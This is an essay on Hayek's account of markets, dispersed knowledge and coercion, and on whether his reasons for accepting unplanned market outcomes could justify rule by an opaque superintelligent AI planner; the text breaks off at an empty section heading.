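# Markets that no one comprehends as a precedent for rule by an opaque superintelligence

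## How a market coordinates knowledge that no one holds

In a market economy, millions of people fit their work to one another's, though none of them oversees or understands the whole. Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an economist and social philosopher who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1974, spent much of his career explaining how this is possible. His explanation can also be used to make what this report calls the argument from markets: if people are right to accept markets that nobody comprehends, then the fact that nobody comprehends an AI is not by itself a reason to stop it from coordinating society. Judging this argument requires a careful account of what a market does without anyone comprehending it, which Hayek worked out during a dispute about socialism.

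### The dispute over economic calculation

The dispute began when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), that a socialist state could not run an economy rationally even if it knew exactly what its citizens wanted. Hayek included an English translation in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935). Mises allowed that people under socialism could still trade consumer goods, such as cigars for cigarettes, and could use money to do so. The problem he saw was with the mines, machines and materials used to make other things. If the state owns every mine and foundry, it never sells ore to anyone, so ore has no price.

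Mises gave the example of a proposed railway that would make it cheaper to move some goods but would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery to build. In a market economy, the builder can work out the savings and the costs in money and subtract one from the other. A planning office can list the same physical quantities, but it has no common unit in which to add hours of labour to tonnes of iron, so it can only guess whether the line is worth building. Mises conceded, in a point that became important later, that an economy in which nothing ever changed could manage without such calculation, because the planners could go on producing the same things in the same way as under the market.

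Socialist economists took the problem seriously. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who moved to the University of Michigan in 1935, answered with what Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* calls market socialism, in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set their prices. Economists could already write the conditions for a balanced economy as simultaneous equations with the prices as unknowns. Hayek and his colleague Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations. As Lange later restated his reply, the board would not need to solve them. It would start with any set of prices, raise a price wherever demand exceeded supply, lower it wherever supply exceeded demand, and continue until the two matched.

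Abba Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, accepted the general plan but thought Lange had given the factory managers the wrong instructions. Lange wanted them to produce at the level where price equals average cost. Lerner argued that they should use marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a plant is already built, its average cost is 60 a tonne including construction, and another tonne would take 40 worth of labour and materials. If a buyer offers 50, Lange's rule leaves the plant idle, although the buyer values the tonne more than anyone else values the labour and materials needed to make it. Under Lerner's rule, managers would produce every unit that sells for at least its marginal cost, and would keep the total cost of their output as low as possible.

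By the late 1930s both sides agreed that an economy needs prices or a substitute for them, but they disagreed about whether a board could supply them. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected to how economists had posed the problem. If one person had all the relevant information about what people want and what means exist, finding the best use of those means would be a matter of logic. Hayek gave the condition that the answer must satisfy: the rate at which users would trade one good for another has to be the same in every use. (If one factory would give up three kilos of copper for a kilo of tin, and another would give up a kilo of tin for one kilo of copper, both gain by trading the tin for two kilos of copper.) But the facts needed for this calculation are never "given" to a single mind. They exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge scattered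 among separate people. For Hayek, society's economic problem is how to make good use of that knowledge when no one can first collect it.

### Seven tonnes of tin

Hayek illustrated the solution with tin. A new use for tin has appeared somewhere in the world, or a source of supply has failed, so users everywhere need to economise. He gave no numbers, but adding a few makes the steps easier to follow.

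Ten buyers each want one tonne. The most eager would pay up to 100 for it, the next up to 95, the next 90, and so on down to 55. As long as ten tonnes reach the market, any price up to 55 sells all of them. The price is 50. Then a mine floods and only seven tonnes arrive. At 50, all ten buyers still want a tonne, but three would have to go without, so buyers start to offer more.

| Price | Buyers who still want a tonne | Tonnes for sale |
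|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 7 |
| 58 | 9 | 7 |
| 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 67 | 7 | 7 |
| 72 | 6 | 7 |

At 72, a seller would have a tonne left over and would cut the price to sell it. The price therefore settles between 65 and 70, and the buyers who would have paid at most 65, 60 and 55 drop out.

Each of them had to know very little. The buyer with a limit of 60 compared that figure with a price of 67 and stopped buying. That took no knowledge of the flood, of who else had dropped out, or of what the remaining seven wanted the metal for. Yet the tin went where buyers valued it most. The limits of the seven who kept buying add up to 595, and of the 120 ways to pick seven buyers out of ten, no other reaches that total. An official who shared out the tin by lot would get 542.5 on average. To do better the official would need to find out which three buyers valued tin least, and every buyer would have a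 reason to exaggerate. (The totals measure willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as on need. A hospital with an empty account might be the buyer at 55.)

Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause of the shortage makes no difference, and the same example illustrates why. Suppose no mine floods and all ten tonnes arrive, but three new buyers from another industry are each willing to pay 120. They buy three tonnes, leaving seven for the original ten buyers. The price again settles between 65 and 70, and the same three original buyers drop out. The two cases look identical to the original buyers, who respond correctly to both.

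The adjustment spreads beyond tin. Buyers who give up tin may switch to a substitute, which raises its price and leads its other users to economise too. A poor seam that was not worth mining when tin sold at 50 may be worth mining at 67. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network, or to the dials an engineer watches to run a machine. Prices can be rigid, and not everyone adjusts by the right amount, but Hayek claimed only that tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction" with no one ordering them to and hardly anyone knowing why.

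Lange's planning board could run this table too. It would post a price of 50, count ten orders against seven tonnes, post 58, count nine, and arrive at 67. The board does as well as the traders when there is one metal and a fixed list of buyers, so Hayek's case against it has to rest on what the example omits. He held that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that real changes are small, local and constant, as when a supplier fails to deliver and another steps in the same day. Mises had made the same point in reverse when he conceded that a board could copy the market's answers if nothing changed. The example also treats tin as a single good, but tin comes in different grades, at different places, on different dates. The statistics that reach a central office lump these together, often obscuring differences that matter to the decision at hand.

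According to Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, Lange received an earlier article by Hayek criticizing his scheme in the summer of 1940 and promised a reply by the autumn, but did not publish one for a quarter of a century. In his 1967 reply, Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second, although he granted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. This answers the objection that the equations are too hard to solve, but not Hayek's 1945 point, because someone still has to find the numbers that go into them.

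### Dispersed and tacit knowledge

Hayek had mostly ordinary knowledge in mind. He mentioned the shipper who makes a living from the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers, the estate agent who knows of openings that will be gone next week, and the person who knows of a machine standing idle. None of this is scientific knowledge, and experts have no advantage in it. Such facts about local circumstances, skills and wants make up dispersed knowledge, which many people each hold a little of and nobody ever gathers in one place. In the tin example, a buyer's limit of 60 already condenses much of this knowledge, such as the state of a furnace, the patience of a customer and the amount of solder left in the storeroom.

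Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. An experienced solderer can see that a joint will fail but may be unable to say how they know. The term does not occur in Hayek's 1945 essay, though later writers often read the idea into it. Hayek came closer to it in the 1960s, when he observed in *Kinds of Order in Society* (reprinted 1981) that people had followed rules of language, law and morals long before anyone could state them. A planner can collect a dispersed fact by asking for it in time, but people cannot report know-how that they cannot state. The planner must either let those people decide or find a way to learn by watching them. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is making this kind of learning much easier.

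On a more radical reading, some of the knowledge does not exist until people trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* offers this as the most charitable reconstruction of his view, while granting that he may never have stated it explicitly. The tin example stipulates that one buyer would pay 60 and no more. A real buyer may have no such figure in mind, and may realise only when the last tonnes are selling at 67 that going without is worse than paying. A good enough collector could in principle gather facts that were merely scattered, but if trading partly creates them, there is no complete set to collect beforehand.

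### Grown orders and made orders

Hayek came to see the market as one kind of order, by which he meant a state of affairs in which knowing one part lets people form expectations about the rest that have a good chance of being right. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he borrowed two Greek words for the two ways an order can arise. A *taxis* is a made order, in which somebody puts the parts in their places, as a general does with an order of battle. A *kosmos* is a grown order, which Hayek also called a spontaneous order. It arises when many separate elements each respond to their own surroundings under shared rules, and nobody designs the resulting pattern.

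His examples from nature show how this limits control. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms but cannot build one by placing each molecule. Anyone can predict the general shape of the curves that iron filings form on paper above a magnet, but the position of a particular filing depends on its weight, its roughness and where it fell. Similarly, a market can grow too complex for any mind to survey because nobody has to survey it, but nobody can settle its details without disturbing the process that produces them.

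Hayek (1968), in *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, argued that the organiser of a made order shapes its outcome to suit his own purposes and can favour whomever he likes, within the limits of what he knows. A grown order has no purpose of its own, though people use it for many of theirs, and it gives no one the power to decide whom it will favour. Real societies mix the two. The company that owns the flooded mine is a made order, run by managers who give instructions, but it operates in a tin market that nobody manages. Hayek also noted that the rules underlying a grown order may themselves be deliberately made. For example, a legislature can write contract law without knowing who will end up with the tin.

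### What no one knows, intends or can explain

Hayek tends to make three claims about markets together: that no one knows all the facts, that no one intends the result, and that no one can explain the result in detail. One of these claims can be true without the others.

Anyone who has read the table above knows all ten buyers' limits and can explain why each of the three dropped out. Yet nobody in the story set out to deprive those three of tin. The outcome is unauthored, meaning that nobody chose it as such, although many people's choices produced it. By contrast, an official who cuts off three buyers on a hunch fully intends the result but knows hardly any of the facts. Ignorance and the absence of intention can therefore each occur without the other.

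Explanation comes in degrees. Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* reports that Hayek thought science could offer only an "explanation of the principle" for complex phenomena, which describes the kind of pattern that will appear but not each event within it. A buyer who has lost out on tin can learn that it became scarcer and that others would pay more for it, but usually cannot trace the particular chain of causes back to a flooded mine. Opacity means that people cannot find out or understand why a decision or outcome that affects them came about. By this definition, markets are opaque about the particular causes of an outcome, though the general principle behind it is fairly clear.

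A process can be opaque to the people it affects even if someone has all the relevant knowledge and chooses the outcome. An official might know every buyer's circumstances, decide deliberately who gets the tin, and reach that decision by a calculation too long for any buyer to follow. This would be at least as opaque to the buyers as the market is, but nothing else Hayek said about markets would be true of it.

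### Legitimacy, ruling will and domination

Whether that difference matters morally depends on what entitles an arrangement to govern people. Legitimacy is the moral standing to govern people, as distinct from being useful to them. An occupying army may run the trains on time and still have no legitimacy. A ruling will is an agent that chooses the overall outcome for others and has the power to impose it. Hayek thought people habitually assume that every social order must have a ruling will, a supreme authority that determines what each person does, and he took the market to be the great counterexample. Domination means being subject to an agent who can interfere in one's choices at will, even if that agent never does.

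Suppose a commissioner gives the seven tonnes of tin to the same seven buyers the market would have served. Someone has now decided that the other three will go without, and if the commissioner answers to nobody, all ten buyers live under domination, including the seven who got what they wanted. Domination can also arise in a market, since the owner of the only tin mine in the world might hold a similar power. Hayek also gave moral reasons for accepting what markets give people, and the case for accepting it has to rest partly on those reasons.

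A superintelligent planner could take the commissioner's place. This would be a single AI system, far more capable than any human, that decides how to allocate a society's resources and tasks. It might allocate tin and everything else better than any market does, through reasoning that nobody under it could follow. Would it then have whatever standing the market has, or does that standing depend on no one being in charge?

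## Why Hayek thought people should accept outcomes no one designed

Hayek thought people should accept market outcomes, even though he did not think markets give people what they deserve or that those who lose out can expect to learn why. He usually gave two reasons together. The first is that everyone, including the ablest ruler, is ignorant of most of what a society's success depends on. The second is that when nobody chooses the outcome, nobody is at the mercy of whoever chooses it. To judge the argument from markets, we need to know how much weight each reason bears, because a superintelligent planner might be far less ignorant than any human ruler, but people would still be at its mercy.

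### Submitting to forces nobody understands

Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, wrote for British readers, many of whom hoped to carry wartime planning over into peacetime. He thought people had begun to revolt against economic forces that they used to put up with, and that the revolt belonged to a wider unwillingness to obey any rule or necessity without understanding the reason for it. He called this attitude often commendable. In economic life, however, he thought it would destroy civilization if people held to it consistently. His argument runs roughly as follows:

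1. In a complex economy, people have to keep adjusting to change. They earn less, move to another occupation, or give up something that has become scarce.
2. Each change has so many causes that no single mind could grasp them all. People who insist on an explanation are likely to blame something obvious and miss the real causes.
3. If everyone refused to adjust until they understood why, the coordination that a complex society depends on would break down.
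4. There are only two ways to adjust without understanding. People can respond to the market, or they can obey someone with the power to direct them.
5. Obeying someone is worse.

Life in a planned economy would be no easier to understand than life in a market economy. Hayek imagined the director of a planned economy trying to tell a worker why he must change jobs. The true reason is that the whole plan requires it, so the director would have to explain and defend the whole plan, which few people could follow. Opacity therefore counts equally against both systems, and step 5 needs a different argument.

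Hayek thought people should accept market outcomes partly because the market leaves them some choice. His 1945 lecture "Individualism: True and False", reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (Hayek, 1948), offers two alternatives, the "hard discipline of the market" or obeying orders. Someone facing the market can at least choose among several unpleasant options, while someone under orders has no choice.

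The rest of Hayek's argument concerns dignity. A firm that turns down an applicant decides only that it does not need that person's services, but Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that a planning authority has to decide how useful a person is and whether he is of use for anything. He thought people bear a loss more easily when it comes from misfortune than when an authority imposes it, though he conceded that long mass unemployment may feel much the same as an imposed loss. He also quoted John Stuart Mill, who thought people might put up with a fixed rule or with chance, but would not let a few people judge everybody unless they believed those few "to be more than men". These are claims about what people will tolerate, and a population in awe of its ruler might tolerate a great deal without that giving the ruler any right to govern.

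Step 4 is the easiest to dispute, since most real economies mix markets with state direction, and Hayek himself wanted the state to do a good deal. He answered that wages, prices and output depend so closely on one another that a planner who overrides the market beyond a certain point has to keep extending the controls. The claim that there is no third option depends on this prediction about politics and economics.

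### Coercion as subjection to another's will

Hayek (1960), in *The Constitution of Liberty*, gave a fuller account of what is wrong with obeying someone. He defined liberty as not being subject to coercion by the arbitrary will of others. He thought a person is coerced when someone else controls their circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, they have to serve the coercer's ends instead of following their own plan.

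On this definition only people can take away liberty. Hayek's example is a rock climber on a difficult pitch who can see just one way off and so has almost no choice, but is entirely free. Even a climber who falls into a crevasse and cannot get out is "unfree" only as a figure of speech. Liberty is also different from wealth or comfort. A courtier who lives in luxury but must obey a prince's every order may be less free than a poor peasant, and a penniless vagabond is freer than a well-fed conscript. Hayek accepted that free people may starve. Critics who think freedom requires decent options will reject this definition, and Hayek replied that they confuse freedom with power.

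The state also coerces people, which Hayek thought necessary to stop them from coercing each other. He held that known, general rules remove most of the harm, because people who know in advance what the law will punish can plan around it, as they do around gravity. Where the state has to pick out individuals, as it does for jury service, he preferred drawing lots. A lottery ignores merit and is no more intelligible to the person it selects than an official's whim, but it gives nobody the power to choose.

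Private owners could also coerce people who had nowhere else to go. Hayek thought that someone with almost no property could still be free as long as many different owners competed to employ and supply him. The opposite extreme would be a planner who controlled all the means of production. His account of the cases in between is less developed. *Hayek's Constitution of Liberty*, a retrospective in *The Review of Austrian Economics*, finds his analysis of coercion and monopoly incomplete because he had no consistent way to explain why the right to refuse to deal is essential in a competitive market but open to regulation under monopoly. This gap matters because the moral standing he gave to market outcomes depends on people having real alternatives.

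### What a worker may complain of

In 1944, Hayek raised the case of a highly trained worker whose hard-won skill suddenly loses its value because of an invention that benefits everybody else. He named no trade, so suppose the worker is a typesetter who spent six years learning to set type by hand and earns 30 a week. Printers buy machines that do the work for much less, books get cheaper, and the best job the typesetter can now find is in a warehouse for 12 a week.

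Hayek wrote that such losses have no moral justification and offend our sense of justice, but he denied that the typesetter has a claim to go on earning 30. In a system where people choose their own work, pay has to reflect how useful the work is to others, because that is how a typesetter knows to leave the trade and an apprentice knows not to enter it. If the state kept paying 30, somebody would have to order people out of typesetting instead. Officials would also have to decide what each claimant should have foreseen and how good his intentions were, and Hayek thought such judgements would be largely arbitrary.

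Income guarantees also move risk onto people who don't have them. Suppose two groups share an income of 100 equally, and a bad year reduces it to 80. Without guarantees, each group gets 40 and loses a fifth of its income. If the first group is guaranteed 50, the second gets 30 and loses two fifths. Hayek thought each guarantee makes those still without one more anxious to get it, until they will give up liberty for it.

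Under Hayek's view, the typesetter can still ask the state for help. *The Road to Serfdom* supports a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing for everyone, state help in organising insurance against sickness and accident, and retraining for people who have to leave wartime industries. The typesetter can also complain when particular people wrong him, such as a printer who cheats on a contract or members of a thriving trade who get the authorities to keep newcomers out. Hayek thought no class had ever exploited another more cruelly than through this kind of exclusion.

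By the 1970s Hayek was making a stronger claim. *The Mirage of Social Justice*, the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, argues that "just" and "unjust" apply to what people do and to the rules they enforce, but not to a pattern of incomes that nobody chose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, there can be no distributive justice "where no one distributes". The encyclopedia compares this to a child being born with a cleft palate. The condition is bad and a surgeon does good by repairing it, but the surgery doesn't correct an injustice, because nobody committed one. Hayek would likewise say that helping the typesetter relieves hardship without correcting a wrong. If an official had set the wage at 12, however, the typesetter could call that decision unjust, even though the wage and the work would be the same.

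The philosopher John Rawls accepted the first part of this argument but rejected its conclusion. He wrote in 1971 that natural facts are neither just nor unjust, but that the way institutions deal with them can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hayek would have called this a non sequitur. Yet Hayek agreed that rules can be unjust, and his test was whether a rule could apply to everyone. The typesetter can therefore ask whether the rules of property and contract behind the fall in his wage are fair. If a legislature can foresee that its rules will ruin some workers, and can reduce the harm at little expense, its choice not to do so is conduct that can be judged just or unjust. Under Hayek's distinction, the market's results are not unjust in themselves, but the people who maintain its rules still have to defend those rules.

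The encyclopedia also reports Adam Tebble's objection that Hayek's rejection of social justice leaves him no basis for a minimum income. This does not seem to follow, since people can have a duty to relieve suffering that no one caused. It is harder to explain why the state may make taxpayers pay for the relief. Hayek admitted that forcing people to fund purposes they do not share is at least not obviously morally justified. He fell back on the thought that most people find it expedient to contribute, provided others contribute to their purposes in turn.

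### If people were omniscient

Near the beginning of *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek wrote that the case for individual freedom rests chiefly on everyone's ignorance of the things their welfare depends on. He conceded that if people were omniscient, and knew their future wants as well as everything that affects their present ones, "there would be little case for liberty". Two pages later he added that the case would largely disappear if we knew how people would use their freedom.

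Hayek thought freedom does good because nobody can tell in advance who will find a better way to make something, or what people will want once they see it. A society therefore does best to let many people try, even though most will achieve nothing remarkable. Someone who already knew which attempts would succeed could order those and skip the rest. This reason for accepting outcomes no one designed therefore weakens as a ruler's knowledge grows.

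But the ruler would have to know an enormous amount. Hayek thought the difference between the wisest person's knowledge and the most ignorant person's was trivial compared with all the knowledge a civilization uses. He also thought that no mind can foresee its own advance, and that free people keep doing things nobody could have predicted. If a society allowed only what the best available knowledge recommended, he argued, it might reach a point where all its predictions came true and it learned nothing new. So a planner who merely knew much more than anyone else would not meet his condition, although the gap between that planner and the rest of society might be far from trivial.

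Econlib (2017) accepts the thought experiment but rejects Hayek's conclusion. It argues that even if everyone knew all of everyone's future wants, people without freedom would still be subject to government force, and a government that knew exactly what they wanted might not intend to give it to them. This is right about most governments, but it shows only that knowledge without goodwill is not enough, and it leaves open what to think of a ruler who had both.

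Some of what Hayek wrote suggests that it would then matter little whether anyone's will ruled. In his 1945 lecture, he derived the demand to limit coercive power from the limits of individual knowledge, and wrote that freedom requires general rules "so long as men are not omniscient". In the 1960 book, he defined liberty as independence from another's arbitrary will, so if omniscience leaves little case for liberty, the case for that independence is equally weak.

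Hayek's account of coercion points the other way. He gave two reasons why coercion is evil: people under it cannot use their own intelligence and knowledge, and they cannot follow their own aims and beliefs. Wasting people's knowledge would matter much less if the ruler already knew everything they know, but the second reason would still hold. Even if the ruler only ever ordered people to do what served their own aims, they would live under domination, like the courtier of an indulgent prince, however much the ruler knew.

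In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek also argued that no amount of learning will bring people to agree on the moral questions that planning raises, such as whose needs come first. An office with every fact about the typesetter, the printers and the readers would still have to decide how much cheaper books are worth compared with one person's livelihood, and it would impose its answer on people who reject it. He also argued that people deserve no credit for doing right when they have no choice, which would be just as true if the ruler always knew what was right.

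The second ground therefore survives without the first. Hayek wrote "little case", not "no case", and in the introduction to *The Constitution of Liberty* he denied that he was reducing liberty to expediency. But he wanted to persuade readers who did not already value liberty for its own sake, so he mostly argued that it is useful to people who know very little. Anyone who uses Hayek against a planner that knows almost everything has to rely on the second ground, which he did not develop very far.

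### The charge of blind submission

Gray (1982), in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, reports a common objection that Hayek's view seems to require "blind submission to the result of any unplanned social process". A blood feud is also a spontaneous order, since nobody designed it. If people ought to accept what no one designed, it is hard to see why they should not accept the feud. Hayek sometimes invited the objection. In 1960 he wrote that the decline of groups with the "wrong" beliefs, not individual wisdom, will ultimately decide what is good or bad.

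Gray replies that spontaneous order is a value-free, explanatory idea. Calling a feud a spontaneous order explains how it keeps going but doesn't recommend it. A few lines before his remark about declining groups, Hayek similarly called it a mistake to infer what our values ought to be from the fact that they evolved. The reply works, but it means Hayek's admirers can't recommend a market just because it is unplanned, any more than they could recommend a feud on that basis. The reasons to accept the market have to come from how it uses people's knowledge and keeps them out of each other's power.

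Hayek's texts also allow people to criticise the rules that produce an outcome. In the 1945 lecture, Hayek asked people to follow conventions they do not understand only while they have "no definite reasons to the contrary". He thought the law of property was unfinished. Simple ownership works well for movable goods, but land, electric power, inventions and literary works raise much harder questions, and he saw almost unlimited scope for designing better rules. Gray adds that for Hayek all criticism has to be "immanent", meaning that people examine one part of their inheritance while taking the rest for granted. For instance, if a patent law gave one firm control of the new machines, the typesetter could object that it undermined the competition that the rest of the law is supposed to protect.

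It is less clear who would carry out the reform. Shearmur (1996), in *Hayek and After*, finds that the earlier Hayek called on governments to improve the legal framework of the market, while some of his later work casts doubt on whether they can, because nobody can simply count on a government to intervene well. Shearmur points out that this argument applies to Hayek's own programme of legal reform as much as to anyone else's. Hayek never gave up on reform altogether, since *Law, Legislation and Liberty* is partly about what a constitution would need to secure personal liberty. But the less he trusted governments to change the rules, the less he could expect the criticism he permitted to improve them.

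Shearmur also questions how an order that its own members think unfair could last. He writes that God might see that all is for the best in the society Hayek favoured, but it is not clear that ordinary citizens would. Hayek himself complained in 1979, in a passage quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek, that most people still refused to accept that a large economy has to run on abstract rules instead of shared goals. In 1944 he had thought that people once submitted to the market out of religious humility or an exaggerated respect for economists, and that it would be far harder to get them to submit by helping them understand why they should.

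## The case for giving opaque AI the same acceptance as markets

Suppose a superintelligent planner, rather than the market, takes away the typesetter's trade and moves him to the warehouse at 12 a week, after a calculation that nobody can follow. He ends up with the same job and wage as he did under the market, and he understands the reason just as little. Hayek thought the typesetter should accept this outcome from the market, so anyone who agrees needs to explain why he may object to it from the planner.

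### The argument in steps

In its strongest form, the argument from markets runs as follows:

1. Markets settle much of what happens to people, including what work they can get and what they can afford, and nobody can explain in detail why a particular person fared as they did.
2. People are right to accept market outcomes all the same, because the market coordinates their work well and nobody in it chooses who will lose.
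3. So the fact that nobody can explain an arrangement's outcomes is not enough to make it wrong for people to live under it.
4. A superintelligent planner could coordinate people's work at least as well as a market, and people could tell from the results that it did.
5. Nobody would choose who loses under the planner either, because the machine has no will of its own and its makers do not decide particular cases.
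6. If an arrangement has every feature that makes the market acceptable, people who accept the market should accept that arrangement too.
7. So people who accept the market should accept the planner.

Many critics of AI could agree with steps 1 to 3, because step 3 allows that opacity may matter in combination with something else. Most people don't mind not knowing why it rained, but they would want to know why a neighbour opened their post. Ignorance about the market may be harmless because, as with rain, nobody's purposes lie behind it. The argument therefore depends heavily on step 5.

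A defender can strengthen the rest of the argument by combining the planner with every protection that Hayek allowed alongside the market, such as a guaranteed minimum income, and by adding elected control over its goals, independent audits and a right of appeal. The defender also doesn't have to show that the planner's outcomes would be just, since Hayek never claimed that for the market. But the argument only addresses people who accept markets, and someone who thinks markets are illegitimate can consistently reject both markets and the planner.

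No published work seems to make the full argument, through step 7. It is assembled here from parts that different people have defended for other purposes. Steps 1 and 2 come from Hayek. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) comes closest to step 3. It treats all three as artificial intelligences because each reduces the world to narrow inputs (bits, entries on forms, prices) and finds patterns in them. Danzig notes that people widely accept opacity in stock markets, and that nobody would need markets if they were predictable. But he thinks opacity ranges from completely acceptable to unacceptable depending on the context, and he expects crises and regulation. He would manage intelligent machines roughly as governments manage junior bureaucrats, with probation, supervision and audits, which falls far short of letting one run the economy.

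The forum post *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* goes further by arguing that markets are already superintelligent, because people organised by markets produce far more than people without them. It applies this argument to whether AI threatens humanity's existence, however, not to whether an AI should govern.

### Markets and AI models as one family

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have made the most developed case for comparing AI with markets. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are older examples. They start from the work of Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited minds build institutions to cope with a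 world too complex for any one person.

Such institutions rely on what Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-graining, replacing a complex reality with a much simpler representation that keeps some of its important features. Macaques do this on a small scale when they exchange signals of submission. The signals add up to a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so a macaque can decide whether to fight without remembering every past encounter in the troop. A census sorts people into categories, and a price reduces supply and demand to one number. A language model does the same with text. Training adjusts the model to capture statistical patterns in an enormous body of writing, which it can then use to produce new text.

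Every coarse-graining, or simplified summary, loses information. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call such summaries "lossy" and note that nobody can reconstruct the original from them. The price of tin is lossy because it does not show why tin became scarce. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, adds that in gaining the benefits of such systems, people have come under the power of things no individual can comprehend.

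If this is right, an AI that nobody understands is less new than it seems. People who object that it is vast and impersonal are describing conditions they already live under. That supports the argument from markets, but the same paper also gives reasons to be careful with it.

One reason is that coarse-grainings can hide who gains. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from William Cronon's history of nineteenth-century Chicago, where a national grain market required a few standard grades. Suppose grain counts as top grade if at least 90% of it is sound. One farmer delivers a bushel that is 98% sound and receives the top-grade price of 100. Another delivers a bushel that is 84% sound and receives 80. The owner of the grain elevator mixes the two. The mixture is 91% sound, so both bushels sell at 100 and the owner makes 20 without improving any grain. These numbers are illustrative, but elevator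 owners did profit by mixing grades. Farmers felt that someone was stealing from them, but they had trouble organising against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain. The market's opacity helped protect the owners' profits, and the farmers were right not to accept it.

Farrell and Shalizi also reject the idea of handing government over to an AI. They discuss a proposal by Justin Bullock and colleagues that a single vast AI system might do all of a bureaucracy's work, which is the closest idea in this literature to step 4. Bullock and colleagues accept that the system might be inscrutable and might reduce individual liberty. Farrell and Shalizi answer that much of officials' work is trading off goals that have no common measure. The American War Production Board, for instance, had to weigh the needs of the war against those of civilians. A computer can find the best plan only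 after somebody has decided how much civilian hardship a tank is worth. This objection holds however capable the machine is. Their other main objection, that models trained to do well on average do badly in rare cases, depends more on how the technology develops.

Above all, Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are agents, and they consider it a category error to see them as self-motivated beings in the making. They grant that an artificial system could in principle become an agent, but they treat that as a separate question. The distinction is harder to apply now than when they wrote, because companies run large models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A superintelligent planner would be an agent anyway, since it would decide how to allocate a whole society's resources. The resemblance between AI and markets is strongest for AI that works like a library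 or a price, but the argument from markets depends on it holding for AI that governs.

### Removing the official's will

Support for step 5 comes from political philosophy. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that governments can make people freer by letting machines apply the law in place of officials. They borrow their account of freedom from Philip Pettit, a philosopher who defines it as the absence of domination. For Pettit, a dominator must be an agent, must be able to interfere in someone's choices intentionally, and must be able to do so arbitrarily, which means without adequate control. (A capitalist system, on this view, may press on people's choices without dominating them.)

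Their main example is police searches. The law may allow a search only on "reasonable suspicion", but because that phrase is vague, the authorities often defer to the officer's judgement. Even if every citizen had an equal say in making the law, whether a particular person gets searched would still depend on what an officer decides. Sparks and Jayaram think a machine would improve matters in three ways:

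- A machine has no will or intentions, so it cannot be a dominator in Pettit's sense.
- It applies its rules without discretion. The answer no longer varies from one official to the next, and if people can find out the rules, they can plan around them.
- Nobody has to please it. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, and nobody's fate depends on a machine's mood.

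This is close to Hayek's preference for general rules over personal orders, and for choosing jurors by lot. Sparks and Jayaram also cite the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sees an advantage in laws inherited from earlier generations because the dead have no continuing social relations with the living and so cannot be their superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of machines.

One objection is that a machine carries out the will of whoever built it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that its makers would still have to fix the criteria in advance instead of deciding each case separately, so people would at least know what to expect. They admit that this would not satisfy many who share Pettit's view, since a legislature can also dominate people through fixed laws. So they add three conditions. Elected representatives or their delegates should introduce the system. Citizens should be able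 to contest its decisions before either a human or another machine. And it should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm might fail all three, because customers don't choose the bank's officials, may have no way to appeal, and may be disadvantaged by criteria that serve only the bank.

A government could meet the first two conditions for a superintelligent planner by holding a vote and setting up a court of appeal, though the court would need evidence to judge appeals. The third is much harder to meet if the planner is opaque, because checking that it considers only acceptable factors requires finding out which factors it considers. Sparks and Jayaram themselves say that the benefit of predictability also depends on transparency. Their defense of automation against the charge that it enforces someone's will works only for machines that people can to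 some extent understand, so a proponent of the argument from markets cannot simply apply their conclusion to a machine that nobody understands.

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) gives a further reason to doubt that automation completes the rule of law. A legislature that wants people to obey a law has to tell them what it is, and people can still break it and face the penalty. Automated systems can secure compliance without telling people the law or leaving them able to break it. For example, a government that bans sales of tin to a certain firm has to publish the ban if it relies on traders to follow it, but not if every payment passes through a machine that blocks such sales.

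Other philosophers deny that domination requires a will. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but the law would effectively punish him only for attacking the man. Gädeke concludes that the unequal system dominates the women, whether or not a mugger appears. Sparks and Jayaram reply that automation would also help with unequal status, since a machine cannot act in bad faith or belong to a higher class. If Gädeke is right, a market that leaves some people with lower standing can dominate them too. That would weaken step 2, the claim that people are right to accept markets, at least as much as the comparison with machines.

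Sparks and Jayaram also admit some unease about what automation would take away. A prisoner can blame a judge, and judges care about being blamed, so prisoners have some influence over them. A prisoner sentenced by a machine can criticise the sentence but has no one present to resent. The typesetter is in the same position when the market lowers his wage, so anyone who finds this intolerable in a machine has to explain why it is tolerable in a market.

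### The charge of a double standard

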